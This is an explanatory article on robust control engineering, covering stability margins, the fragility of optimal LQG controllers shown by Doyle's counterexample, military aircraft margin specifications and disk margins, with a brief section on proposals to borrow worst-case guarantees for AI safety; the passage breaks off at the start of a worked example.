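# Robust control theory as an engineering precedent for worst-case guarantees

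## What does it mean for a controller to be robust?

Robust control is a branch of control engineering whose aim is to design feedback controllers that work on every system in a stated set, not only on the one mathematical model the designer starts from. The field took shape in the late 1970s and 1980s, after engineers found that controllers optimal for a model could fail when the real system differed slightly from it.

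### Plant, controller and closed loop

Engineers use the word "plant" for the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a telescope mirror. A sensor measures the plant's output. The controller compares the measurement with a desired value, called the reference, and computes an input to the plant that should shrink the difference. With this feedback, the plant and controller form a closed loop, because the controller's actions affect the measurements it later receives.

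Feedback control is old, and so is its main hazard, instability. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces feedback from the float valves of Greek water clocks to the centrifugal governor, which Boulton and Watt fitted to their steam engines at the end of the 1780s. Friction could make governors "hunt", swinging around the right speed without settling on it. In 1840 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, showed mathematically that a governor meant to keep a telescope pointed at a star could become unstable, and in 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out the exact conditions for stability in a simple governor model. Åström's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) explains that feedback reduces the effect of disturbances and makes good systems from bad components, but it can cause instability and feeds measurement noise into the system.

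A designer builds a controller from a nominal model, a set of equations that represents the plant. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) distinguishes the real system from three successive idealisations of it: a physical idealisation made of perfect masses and resistors, the full equations for that idealisation, and the simplified equations that a designer can handle. Each step leaves something out, so trusting the finished design always takes what the book calls a "leap of faith". This is much of the reason for using feedback, because if the model were exact and nothing disturbed the plant, the designer could compute the right inputs in advance and do without the sensor. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) adds that a model is reasonable only for a certain range of inputs, which its makers rarely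 specify.

A small example can carry most of the ideas. Take a cart on a track. The controller commands the cart's velocity u, and the cart's position y is the running total, or integral, of that velocity. The controller commands a velocity proportional to the remaining distance from the target r:

u = k (r − y)

If the cart responds at once, its distance from the target shrinks exponentially, like e^(−kt), for any positive k, and a larger k makes it shrink faster. Now suppose the motor responds 0.1 seconds late, so the cart's velocity depends on where the cart was 0.1 seconds earlier. With a small k, the delay hardly matters because the cart moves little in that time. With a large k, the cart passes the target before the command to stop takes effect, and the correction sends it too far the other way. If k is above 15.7, these swings grow.

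Doyle and colleagues call a feedback loop stable if bounded signals from outside produce bounded signals everywhere inside the loop. Checking only that the output follows the reference is not enough, as an example in lecture notes by Johansson at KTH in Stockholm shows. The plant is unstable on its own, and the controller cancels the unstable part in the equations. The output follows the reference smoothly, but a small disturbance at the plant's input makes the output grow without limit.

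### Loop gain and the two sensitivities

The figure of 15.7 comes from frequency response, the main tool of classical control. A sine wave fed into a stable linear system eventually produces a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a shift in time, or phase. A pure delay of 0.1 seconds does not change the size but makes a wave of frequency ω (in radians per second) lag by 0.1ω radians. An integrator divides the size by ω and adds a lag of 90 degrees.

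The loop gain L is the combined effect of one trip around the loop, through controller and plant. In the usual notation, where 1/s stands for integration and e^(−0.1s) for the delay, the cart has

L = k e^(−0.1s) / s

At each frequency ω, L is a complex number. In this example, its magnitude is k/ω and its phase lag is 90 degrees plus 0.1ω radians. The critical value is L = −1, where a wave returns from its trip around the loop at full size and half a cycle late. Subtracting it from the reference inverts it again, so the wave is back in step with itself and continues indefinitely. In 1932, Harry Nyquist of Bell Labs turned this into a general test for stability. The engineer plots L as a curve in the complex plane and counts how many times the curve winds around −1. Bissell notes that measured data are enough for the plot, so the test needs no equations for the plant.

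A shorter test works for a loop as simple as the cart's. The size of L must be less than 1 at the frequency where the lag reaches 180 degrees. This test is called the Bode stability criterion, and its conditions, stated in lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara, allow for the single integrator in the example. The cart's lag reaches 180 degrees when 0.1ω = π/2, which gives ω = 15.7. The size of L there is k/15.7, so the loop is stable for every positive k below 15.7.

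Two functions of L describe how well a stable loop works. The sensitivity, S = 1/(1+L), gives the tracking error as a fraction of the reference. The complementary sensitivity, T = L/(1+L), gives the output as a fraction of the reference. With k = 5 and a target that swings slowly, at 0.5 radians per second, S has size 0.1, so the tracking error is a tenth of the target's swing. At 11.5 radians per second, S has size 1.6, so the error is larger than the swing itself and the cart would track the target better by standing still.

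Doyle and colleagues show that S is also the ratio of a small relative change in T to the small relative change in the plant that caused it, which is another reason for the name "sensitivity". At 0.5 radians per second, a plant that is one per cent off its model changes the cart's response by only 0.1 per cent. This is how engineers use feedback to build good systems from poor components. Harold Black used the effect in the amplifier he conceived in 1927 for long-distance telephone lines, giving up amplification to reduce distortion.

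The two functions always add up to one:

S + T = 1

The designer wants S to be small so that the system tracks accurately, and T to be small so that sensor noise and neglected dynamics have little effect on the loop. Both cannot be small at the same frequency, so designers usually keep S small at low frequencies, where reference signals vary and models are good, and T small at high frequencies, where noise is strong and models are poor.

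### Gain margin and phase margin

A stable loop may still be close to instability. Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Labs, introduced two measures of how close it is. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes them as safety factors for the mismatch between model and plant. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop tolerates.

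For k = 5, the gain margin is 15.7/5, or about 3.1, because the cart becomes unstable at k = 15.7. The phase margin is 180 degrees minus the lag at the frequency where L has size 1, which is ω = 5. The lag there is 90 degrees plus half a radian, or about 119 degrees, so the phase margin is about 61 degrees. Extra lag usually comes from extra delay, and at 5 radians per second, 61 degrees of lag corresponds to 0.21 seconds of delay. The cart would therefore stay stable until its total delay reached 0.31 seconds.

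| k | Tracking error at 0.5 rad/s | Largest value of S | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1.2 | 7.9 | 79° |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 61° |
| 10 | 5% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 33° |
| 15.7 | 3% | no limit | 1 | 0° |

Slow tracking improves down the table, while every measure of safety gets worse. Seiler and colleagues give typical requirements as a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The cart meets both at k = 5 and neither at k = 10.

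Each margin measures tolerance to one kind of error with everything else held at its nominal value, but real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at once. At k = 5 the cart remains stable if either its gain or its delay doubles, but not if both do, because the product of gain and delay must stay below π/2. Seiler and colleagues construct a more extreme loop, with a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerance to any gain between 0.2 and 2.1 times the nominal one. Its curve still passes so close to −1 that a small joint change in gain and phase destabilises it. Engineers who shaped simple controllers by hand seldom produced such loops. Seiler and colleagues warn that the danger grows when a computer optimises over a rich class of controllers, since it can raise both margins while making the loop less tolerant of combined errors.

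A better single number is the shortest distance from the curve to −1, which equals one divided by the largest value of S. For the cart, it is 0.63 at k = 5 and 0.32 at k = 10. But this number doesn't account for how accurate the model is at the relevant frequency. Seiler and colleagues compare the measured responses of many hard disk drives with a simple design model. The model fits well at low frequencies, but above a certain frequency the measured responses vary widely around it, so a phase margin of 45 degrees may be ample for a slow controller and too small for a fast one.

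### Optimal design and robust design

Margins describe a controller that engineers have already chosen. During the Cold War, engineers increasingly chose controllers by optimising a measure of performance, such as fuel or flight time. Bissell explains that missiles and spacecraft had accurate equations of motion, and that these design methods displaced the graphical methods of Nyquist and Bode.

Optimal design takes one model, P₀, and a cost J, often an average over random disturbances, and looks for the controller K with the lowest cost:

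minimise J(P₀, K) over K

For the cart, suppose that the designer does not know about the delay. Let the cost be the squared distance from the target plus 1/400 of the squared velocity, added up over time. The best possible controller for the delay-free model is then the proportional one with k = 20. No other controller, however elaborate, has a lower cost on that model. On the real cart, with its delay of 0.1 seconds, k = 20 is unstable. Nothing in the calculation was wrong. The cost simply contained no term for the chance that the model was, and the optimum lay where a small error in the model was fatal. (Real optimal controllers of the 1970s, of the type known as LQG, could fail in a comparable way.)

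Robust design starts from a set of plants and asks for acceptable performance on all of them:

find K such that J(P, K) ≤ γ for every P in the set

Here γ is the worst cost the designer will accept. If the designer knows only that the delay is between 0 and 0.1 seconds, k = 20 fails this requirement and k = 5 meets it. But if the delay is actually zero, the cart accumulates four times as much squared error on its way to the target with k = 5 as it would with k = 20.

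The robust problem can be pictured as a game against an imaginary opponent who looks at the controller and then picks the worst plant in the set. Economists have borrowed this method, and QuantEcon's lecture *Robustness* argues that it isn't paranoid, because the designer need not believe that the worst case will happen. The designer uses the opponent to compute a level of performance that holds whichever model in the set is true.

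### The form of a worst-case guarantee

For Doyle and colleagues, robustness requires "a controller, a set of plants, and some characteristic of the system". A controller is robust only with respect to a particular set and characteristic, so calling it robust without naming them conveys very little. A worst-case guarantee therefore has the form "for every member of this set, this holds". For example, with k = 5, the cart's closed loop is stable for every delay from 0 to 0.1 seconds.

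The classical margins are guarantees of this kind. MIT's engineering lecture *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) represents the true plant as the nominal plant multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is an unknown relative error. A phase margin above 61 degrees would mean that the loop is stable for every δ that shifts the phase by up to 61 degrees without changing the gain. A gain margin guarantees stability for a range of errors that change only the gain. These guarantees hold even if the error varies with frequency, provided it stays within the allowed set and the true plant has as many unstable modes as the model.

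A robustness claim contains no probabilities, so a rare plant in the set counts as much as a common one. It also needs a proof, because it covers every plant in a set that is usually infinite. Testing a hundred delays on the cart would support the claim, but only the inequality for gain and delay proves it.

A guarantee covers only the plants in its set, and a loop may be stable or unstable outside it. The cart's guarantee covers delays up to 0.1 seconds. The cart is still stable at 0.2 seconds and unstable at 0.4 seconds, but nobody could tell these two cases apart from the guarantee alone. The proof also cannot establish that the real plant belongs to the set. Engineers must judge that from measurement and experience, so relying on the guarantee means trusting their judgement.

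People who want guarantees for AI systems look to robust control theory because it offers proofs about machines that nobody can model exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes that developers of high-risk systems supply a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what is safe. This is close to the form of a robust control guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach in its research agenda, and *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues for control theory in particular because current alignment methods often lack formal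 guarantees and robustness to worst cases. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) finds a precedent in the aerospace systems, power grids and chemical plants of the mid-twentieth century, which engineers learned to control by measuring and correcting a few important quantities, without fully understanding the whole system. It also acknowledges that generative models, which are strongly nonlinear and have up to trillions of parameters, differ from the systems for which engineers developed classical control. *At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, 2026) is more sceptical about the mathematics itself, and argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

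## Why did optimal LQG controllers turn out to be fragile?

The cart controller with k = 20 is a small example of a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It had the lowest possible cost on its model but was unstable on the real cart. LQR requires the plant's full state. When sensors cannot measure all of it, linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies LQR to the estimate. LQR has a guaranteed tolerance to errors in gain or phase. In the late 1970s engineers found that LQG has no such guarantee, and that its tolerance can be close to zero.

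### The linear quadratic regulator

An LQR design describes the plant by its state x, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities that sums up everything about the plant's past that matters for its future. The model is linear:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe the plant. The designer chooses weights Q and R for a cost that adds up squared deviations and squared effort over time:

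J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

A large Q relative to R gives tighter control at the price of larger inputs. The best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, u = −Kx. To find K, the designer solves the Riccati equation for an unknown matrix X and sets K = R⁻¹BᵀX:

AᵀX + XA − XBR⁻¹BᵀX + Q = 0

For the cart, every matrix is a single number, with A = 0, B = 1, Q = 1 and R = 1/400. The equation becomes 400X² = 1, so X = 1/20 and K = 20.

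The Riccati equation also contains information about robustness. For a plant with one input, rearranging it gives

|1 + L|² = 1 + g\*Qg / R

where L is the loop gain and g is the state's response to a sine wave of unit size at the input. The last term is a weighted sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and therefore |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase Margin*, credit this inequality to Rudolf Kalman. Geometrically, the curve of L never enters the circle of radius 1 around the critical point −1.

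Both classical margins follow from that circle. If the plant's gain is a times its nominal value, the loop gain is aL, which equals −1 where L = −1/a. For every a greater than one half, the point −1/a lies between −2 and 0, inside the circle, which L never enters. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain falls to just over half its nominal value or rises without limit. An error that shifts only the phase can bring L to −1 only from a point where L has size 1. All such points outside the circle are at least 60 degrees from −1, so the loop tolerates any phase shift of less than 60 degrees.

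Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the result to plants with several inputs and to some nonlinear and time-varying errors. The result holds when every input has its own gain error at the same time, or when every input has its own phase error. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that R must be diagonal, meaning the cost contains no products of different inputs. They construct an LQR with a non-diagonal R and an arbitrarily small gain margin.

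Even margins this large may mean little in practice, as the cart shows. On the delay-free model, the loop with k = 20 has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees. Its loop gain has a magnitude of 1 at 20 radians per second, where a delay of only 0.079 seconds uses up the whole phase margin, and the real cart has a delay of 0.1 seconds. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* shows that doubling K raises the guaranteed phase margin from 60 to about 76 degrees. But doubling the cart's gain also halves the delay it tolerates.

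Lehtomaki and colleagues point to the more general difficulty that |1 + L| ≥ 1 can hold at high frequencies only if the magnitude of L falls no faster than 1/ω. In physical systems it falls at least as fast as 1/ω², because motors, sensors and structures all add lag. The curve of a real loop therefore enters the circle at some frequency, so the LQR inequality holds only for the model.

### The Kalman filter and LQG

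Few plants have a sensor for every state. An aircraft may carry gyroscopes and accelerometers but no reliable measurement of sideslip, the angle at which the air meets it from the side. LQG handles this by adding random noise to the model and estimating the state from what the sensors do measure:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w
y = Cx + v

The process noise w stands for disturbances such as gusts, and v is sensor noise. The Kalman filter is a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant and corrects itself with each measurement:

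dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + F(y − Cx̂)

The estimate x̂ moves as the model predicts, plus a correction proportional to the difference between the actual measurement y and the predicted one. A second Riccati equation gives the filter gain F that minimizes the mean squared error. If the designer assumes strong process noise and an accurate sensor, F is large and the estimate follows the measurements closely. If the sensor is poor, F is small and the estimate depends mostly on the model.

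The LQG controller then applies the LQR gain to the estimate, u = −Kx̂. The designer can compute K as if the state were known exactly and F as if there were no controller, and together they still give the lowest expected cost. The combined loop is always stable when the plant matches the model.

Bernhardsson and Åström write in *Control System Design* that LQG became popular because it automates the design, handles many inputs and outputs at once, and shows the best performance any controller could reach on the model. They also list the LQR margins among its attractions. According to Doyle's *Robust and optimal control* (1996), when critics complained that LQG ignored gain and phase margins, its supporters cited the LQR margins as a sign of inherent robustness.

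### The submarine and the aircraft

The first attempts to use LQG on realistic problems disappointed its supporters. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, date the turning point to 1975 at MIT's Electronic Systems Laboratory. The laboratory's head, Michael Athans, had been a leading advocate of LQG and was a consultant to a classified study at Systems Control Inc., which designed an LQG controller for a Trident submarine. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly.

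Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a more specific fault, from a study for Trident's automatic depth control. When one of the two actuators reached its limit, or saturated, the closed loop became unstable. Saturation acts like a loss of gain, since a larger command no longer produces a larger response, and LQR guarantees stability only for gains down to half the designed value. P. K. Wong, a student of Athans, took up the problem in a 1975 master's thesis and proved that LQR tolerates simultaneous gain changes in several inputs. Wong and Athans later proposed replacing the Riccati equation with a simpler one, which lets the gain of any input fall to zero without causing instability. This works only if the plant is stable without a controller.

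The second case was the F-8C Crusader, a jet that NASA used to test digital flight control. In *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, a 1975 conference paper, Athans, Greene and colleagues describe how they set the weights. They decided, for example, that a vertical acceleration of 6 g should justify moving the elevator, which pitches the nose, at its maximum rate. They designed separate LQG controllers for a range of speeds and altitudes. Another algorithm estimated the probability that each controller had the right model and blended their commands accordingly. They warn that a controller designed for one flight condition may make the aircraft unstable in another.

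This adaptive system performed well overall in simulations, but by 1977 the team was more cautious. Safonov and Fan quote a later paper on the project that reports "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need for "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the design. Safonov and Fan blame both disappointments on neglected stability margins. Their diagnosis is plausible, but they were participants in the field and made it in retrospect. The submarine study was classified, and the aircraft's controller had an adaptive layer that could itself cause trouble, so neither case isolates what was wrong with LQG.

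Safonov and Fan write that control theorists had no mathematical formulation of robustness in early 1975. Since the 1950s, most textbooks had treated the phase margin as little more than a way to estimate how a loop would respond, and most doctoral students in control no longer studied classical methods. Theorists proved that their controllers were stable and optimal if the model was accurate enough, but they did not ask how accurate it had to be.

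Some people had anticipated the problem in 1971. Athans described dealing with modelling inaccuracy as probably the most pressing need, and Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran objected that LQG, though optimal, did not ensure an adequate stability margin when the gains of several loops changed together. Engineers nevertheless continued to check one loop at a time.

### Doyle's counterexample

By 1977 theorists knew that LQR had guaranteed margins, and it remained possible that LQG had some too, perhaps smaller ones. In 1978 John Doyle, one of a group of consultants at Honeywell in Minneapolis, settled the question with an example that has two states, one input and one measurement:

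dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Both states grow without control. The input acts only on the second state, and the sensor measures only the first. The process noise w has intensity σ and enters both states equally, while the sensor noise has intensity 1. The LQG controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q sets how heavily deviations count relative to control effort.

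The two Riccati equations have simple solutions. The controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter adds d(y − x̂₁) to the rate of change of each estimate, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q)
d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the input act on the real plant with gain m, while the controller still contains a model with gain 1. The plant and the filter have two states each, so the closed loop has four, and its stability depends on a polynomial of degree four. All the polynomial's coefficients must be positive. Only the last two contain m, and they give the conditions

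d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0
1 + (1 − m)df > 0

At q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10. The first condition fails if m falls below 0.92, and the second fails if m rises above 1.01. So an optimal controller for an ordinary-looking problem becomes unstable if the plant's gain is slightly more than one per cent higher than the model's. (The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full stability test puts the lower limit at 0.93.)

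The product df appears in both conditions, so larger values of q and σ leave less room for error. If sensors measured both states exactly and the controller were LQR, the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f. The following figures come from the full stability test:

| q and σ | f and d | Stable gains with LQG | Stable gains with LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.92 to 1.04 | above 0.40 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.93 to 1.01 | above 0.20 |
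| 10,000 | 102 | 0.99 to 1.0001 | above 0.02 |

The same change of weights widens the LQR margin and narrows the LQG one. Engineers who wanted a less sensitive loop commonly raised the weight on deviations or assumed more process noise, but in Doyle's example both remedies make the loop more fragile. Even as q and σ approach zero, f and d never fall below 4, so a gain increase of more than 1/16, or about six per cent, always makes the loop unstable.

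### Why the estimator removes the guarantee

The filter computes its prediction from the command u and a fixed model of what that command does. If the plant's real gain is m, the error in the estimate, e = x − x̂, follows

de/dt = (A − FC)e + (m − 1)Bu + noise

When m = 1, the command does not affect the estimation error, which dies away at its own rate, so the designer can compute K and F separately. When m differs from 1, each command adds to the estimation error, and the error affects the next command through u = −Kx̂. This creates a second feedback loop, which the separate calculations of K and F do not include. In Doyle's example, the amplification around this loop at very low frequencies is (m − 1)df. With f = d = 10 and m = 1.01, it equals 1, so a constant error comes back at full size and never dies away.

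The LQR controller and the Kalman filter are each robust on their own. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the filter satisfies a mirror image of the LQR inequality, and that both sets of margins still hold in the combined system, but at points inside the LQG controller. An error at such a point changes the command before the filter receives it, so the filter's prediction stays correct. A real modelling error occurs in the plant, after the filter has received the command. The margins would hold there too if the filter's internal model changed along with the plant, but in practice that model is fixed.

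### How fragile LQG is in practice

Doyle's example proves that LQG has no guaranteed margin, but not that a typical LQG controller is fragile. In an example from UC Berkeley lecture notes (2016), LQR has a phase margin of about 65 degrees and an infinite gain margin. The corresponding LQG controller has a phase margin of 33 degrees and tolerates a threefold increase in gain. These margins are seriously reduced, but the loop is still usable. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that LQG sometimes has better margins than LQR on the same plant. They also plot a published LQG design with a phase margin below 10 degrees, and warn that such designs can look quite reasonable when engineers judge them by their response over time.

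LQG designers have to check the stability margins of every design, as engineers who shape loops by hand routinely do. According to lecture notes by MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), an LQG controller may work very well at the nominal plant gain but be unstable when the gain is ten per cent higher or lower. Lehtomaki and colleagues consider LQG a reasonable starting point that usually needs a fair amount of iteration.

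A designer can change the assumed noise. In Doyle's example, w pushes both states equally, which is unusual. Disturbances more often enter a plant where the input does, which here means through the second state only. With this change, q = 1 and a noise intensity of 1, the loop still tolerates gains only between 0.91 and 1.08, and its phase margin is 9 degrees. But increasing the assumed noise now makes the loop more robust. At an intensity of one million, it tolerates gains from 0.52 to 6 and has a phase margin of 51 degrees. At 10¹², the phase margin is 61 degrees, almost the same as with LQR.

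This is a case of loop transfer recovery, which Doyle and Stein (1979) introduced in *Robustness with observers* to give an estimator-based controller the same loop gain as LQR. The designer adds fictitious noise at the plant's input when computing the filter and gradually increases it. The filter then gives less weight to the predicted effect of the command and more to the measurements, so an error in the plant's gain does less damage. As the noise grows, the loop gain approaches that of LQR at each frequency, and the LQR margins return. By 1981 Doyle and Gunter Stein, who led the Honeywell group, had made this part of a general design method in which the engineer first chooses LQR weights that give the loop a good shape and then recovers that shape with the filter. The weights and noise intensities become settings for adjusting the loop and no longer describe real costs and disturbances.

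The resulting controller is no longer optimal, because its filter is designed for fictitious noise rather than the real noise. The filter's high gain also passes more sensor noise to the actuators. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that the procedure requires a minimum-phase plant, which is roughly one whose input can be calculated from its output without the calculation becoming unstable. The requirement arises because the recovery filter comes close to performing this calculation. An aircraft that first sinks when the pilot commands a climb is not minimum-phase. The procedure restores the margins at either the plant's input or its output, but not necessarily at both.

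A PID controller, which is much simpler, does well on Doyle's plant. It acts on the present error, the error's running total and its rate of change. With a standard tuning rule, it keeps the loop stable for any gain above a third of the nominal value and has a phase margin of 46 degrees. But it reacts faster than the LQR design and tolerates less extra delay, 0.08 seconds against 0.27. Still, at least by these measures, the plant itself is not especially hard to control robustly. As with the cart, the cost function did not include robustness.

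Looking back in 1996, Doyle called even the LQR guarantees "of no practical value" and the whole idea of guaranteed margins "a bit silly". Loop transfer recovery can restore a margin of 60 degrees, but the engineer must still judge whether that is enough for the particular plant. Researchers therefore began to include a description of the model's errors in the design problem, which led to H-infinity control in the 1980s.

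## What safety margins must an aircraft's control system have?

The US Air Force set minimum stability margins for all its piloted aircraft in MIL-F-9490D, a flight control specification issued in June 1975 that it could write into contracts with manufacturers. Engineers most often quote the gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and the phase margin of 45 degrees, which come from the middle of a larger table.

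### The 1975 requirement

The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (1975), written by Boeing engineers, reproduces the requirement with commentary. The required margin depends on the airspeed and on the frequency of the "mode", a natural motion of the aircraft with its control system switched on. In the slowest modes, the aircraft gently trades height for speed and back again. The fastest modes bend the wings and fuselage, and engineers call them aeroelastic because the airflow and the flexible structure act on each other.

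| Frequency of the mode | Normal operating speeds | Limit airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | 4.5 dB (factor 1.7), 30° | 3 dB (factor 1.4), 20° |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first aeroelastic mode | 6 dB (factor 2), 45° | 4.5 dB (factor 1.7), 30° |
| Above the first aeroelastic mode | 8 dB (factor 2.5), 60° | 6 dB (factor 2), 45° |

These margins apply to both increases and decreases, so a loop in the middle row must stay stable when its gain doubles and when it halves. A loss of gain matters because some airframes are unstable without feedback. Below the minimum operating speed, the specification requires a gain margin of 6 decibels and sets no phase margin. At 15 per cent above the limit airspeed, the aircraft need only be stable with its nominal gain and phase.

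The required margin increases with frequency because models and tests become less accurate at higher frequencies. It is smaller at the limit airspeed because the Air Force accepted less stability outside the normal operating range.

The manufacturer must achieve these margins with the least favourable centre of gravity, mass distribution and load of external stores, throughout the operating range and on the ground. The requirement therefore has the form of a worst-case guarantee that the loop is stable for every permitted loading and flight condition and every gain error up to the stated factor. A loop with small persistent oscillations still counts as stable if they stay within a separate limit, because real actuators have play and friction. The Air Force also allowed for ageing. Every loop needs a gain margin of 6 decibels at zero airspeed, and must still have 4.5 decibels after the manufacturer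 has run the system through its wear tests.

### Errors nobody has listed

The commentary gives several reasons for requiring margins. The equations and data behind the nominal model contain errors. Hardware varies with temperature, manufacturing tolerances, wear and minor failures, and maintenance crews make mistakes in calibration and installation. Designers also analyse only selected flight conditions, so the aircraft may behave differently between them. Finally, air forces modify their aircraft after delivery, and over several years even minor modifications can together change the stability margins significantly.

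A margin can cover all these errors without anyone identifying them, because a loop's gain is the product of its parts' gains and its lag is the sum of their lags. If the elevator is 40 per cent more effective than the model predicts and a sensor reads 40 per cent too high, the loop gain is 1.96 times its nominal value, just within the 6-decibel margin. The result would be the same if the two errors were in any other parts of the loop. Checking a list of possible errors one by one gives no protection against an error missing from the list.

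The specification also allowed an alternative that relied on such a list. With the Air Force's approval, a manufacturer could replace the table's margins with ones derived from a sensitivity analysis. The manufacturer would estimate how far gain and phase in service might differ from the tested or predicted values, and choose an acceptable probability of exceeding that range based on how critical the control function was. The resulting margins had to be at least half those in the table, which kept some protection against unlisted errors.

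### How manufacturers show compliance

The obvious way to test a gain margin is to raise the gain until the aircraft starts to oscillate. This measures only the margin of the mode that oscillates first, which is normally a slow one. Engineers can't raise the gain further to measure the margins of the faster modes, which the specification requires to be the largest. The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory therefore expected most manufacturers to show compliance by analysis.

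Engineers can use ground and flight tests to correct most modelling errors at low frequencies. This is difficult at high frequencies, because mock-ups are approximate, flight time is short and the usual instruments are limited.

The analysis must also include the major nonlinearities. For example, a control surface has a maximum speed, so it lags more when responding to a large, rapid command than to a small one. Manufacturers could combine linear analysis, which usually represents structural bending better, with simulation, which handles speed limits and mechanical play better.

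Ground tests can also expose a loop that the analysis left out. A new autopilot for the B-52 bomber let the pilot steer through the control column. When engineers first installed it in one aircraft, the column began to oscillate 4.2 times a second on the ground, and the swings grew until the autopilot disconnected itself. This loop ran through the column and a force sensor and did not depend on airflow, so it could become unstable in a parked aircraft. The engineers fixed the problem by changing a filter and moving the sensor. The commentary recommends that analyses of such loops include the inertia of the column and, in some cases, of the pilot.

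For the fast structural modes, the recommended practice is to filter the feedback signal so that the loop gain stays below 1 at those frequencies. A wave then shrinks with each trip around the loop and dies away whatever its phase, so the designer does not need to predict the phase. Engineers call this gain stabilisation.

### Where the numbers came from

The commentary describes margins of 6 decibels and 45 degrees as "in the range of values used in previous successful procurements" and as the minimum for largely trouble-free service. It does not derive them from a model of the likely errors. Two earlier reports that it cites disagree about the margin at zero airspeed, with one recommending 6 decibels and the other 12, which is a factor of four. The successful aircraft are evidence that margins in this range were sufficient for aircraft like them, but not that smaller margins would have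 failed or that the same margins will suffice for a very different aircraft.

The Air Force soon had two manufacturers check the whole specification against aircraft they had designed and built under earlier requirements. Northrop used the YF-17, a prototype fighter that pilots normally flew through an electronic control system. Lockheed-Georgia used the C-5A, a transport weighing up to 769,000 pounds. According to the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (1977), the companies compared each paragraph of the specification with existing analyses and test results, and judged whether it was too lenient, too strict or good as it stood.

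Northrop and Lockheed disagreed about the stability margin requirement. Northrop rated it good as it stood, although the YF-17 met it only in part, while Lockheed rated it too strict, even though the C-5A met it in full. Both companies were satisfied with sensitivity analysis as an alternative. Northrop also called for more research on the margins, using real-time simulation of structural modes that interact with the electronic controls.

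This is weak evidence about the margin values. The companies asked whether the requirement was practical, accurate and complete, but nobody varied the margins to find the values at which an aircraft had problems. Northrop attributed most of the YF-17's shortfalls across the whole specification to its being a prototype, so its partial compliance is little evidence of whether a production fighter could meet the table. The study did not attempt to reconcile the two companies' recommendations.

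The requirement later moved from a military specification to an industry standard. On 22 April 2008, the Department of Defense replaced the 1975 specification with *Flight Control Systems* (2008), numbered MIL-DTL-9490E. According to its cover page, it is inactive for new designs after that day, and designers should use Aerospace Standard AS94900, from the engineering society SAE, instead. AS94900 has its own table of gain and phase margin requirements. Some aircraft, including the X-29, a highly unstable research aeroplane, have flown with less than 6 decibels of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin.

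### Gain and phase changing together

MIL-F-9490D tests gain and phase separately. The extreme loop that Seiler and colleagues constructed has large margins, although its curve passes close to −1. It would therefore meet the requirement in the middle row of the table, but a 10 per cent gain increase combined with 5 degrees of extra lag makes it unstable.

The specification also requires engineers to vary one feedback path at a time while holding the others at their nominal values. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a workshop lecture, warns that this practice can be overly optimistic.

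For a single loop, a disk margin allows for joint errors in gain and phase. It multiplies the loop gain L by a complex number f, whose size is the gain error and whose angle is the phase error. With no error, f = 1. In the most common version,

f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ)

where δ is any complex number of size less than α. For α below 2, the possible values of f fill a disk in the complex plane that contains 1. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the disk.

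To compute it, start from a stable loop and let the error grow. The loop reaches the edge of stability when fL = −1 at some frequency. Substituting the expression for f and solving for δ gives

δ = 2(1 + L) / (1 − L)

The disk margin is the smallest size of this δ over all frequencies. Since the sensitivity S is 1/(1 + L), this is the same as

α = 1 / max |S − ½|

A loop with disk margin α tolerates any gain change, up or down, of less than a factor of (2 + α)/(2 − α), any phase change of less than 2 arctan(α/2), and any combination of the two inside the disk. A disk margin of 0.67 covers gain changes of 6 decibels but phase changes of only 37 degrees. Covering 45 degrees requires an α of 0.83, which also covers gain changes of 7.7 decibels.

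Seiler and colleagues use this loop as an example:

L = 25 / (s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10)

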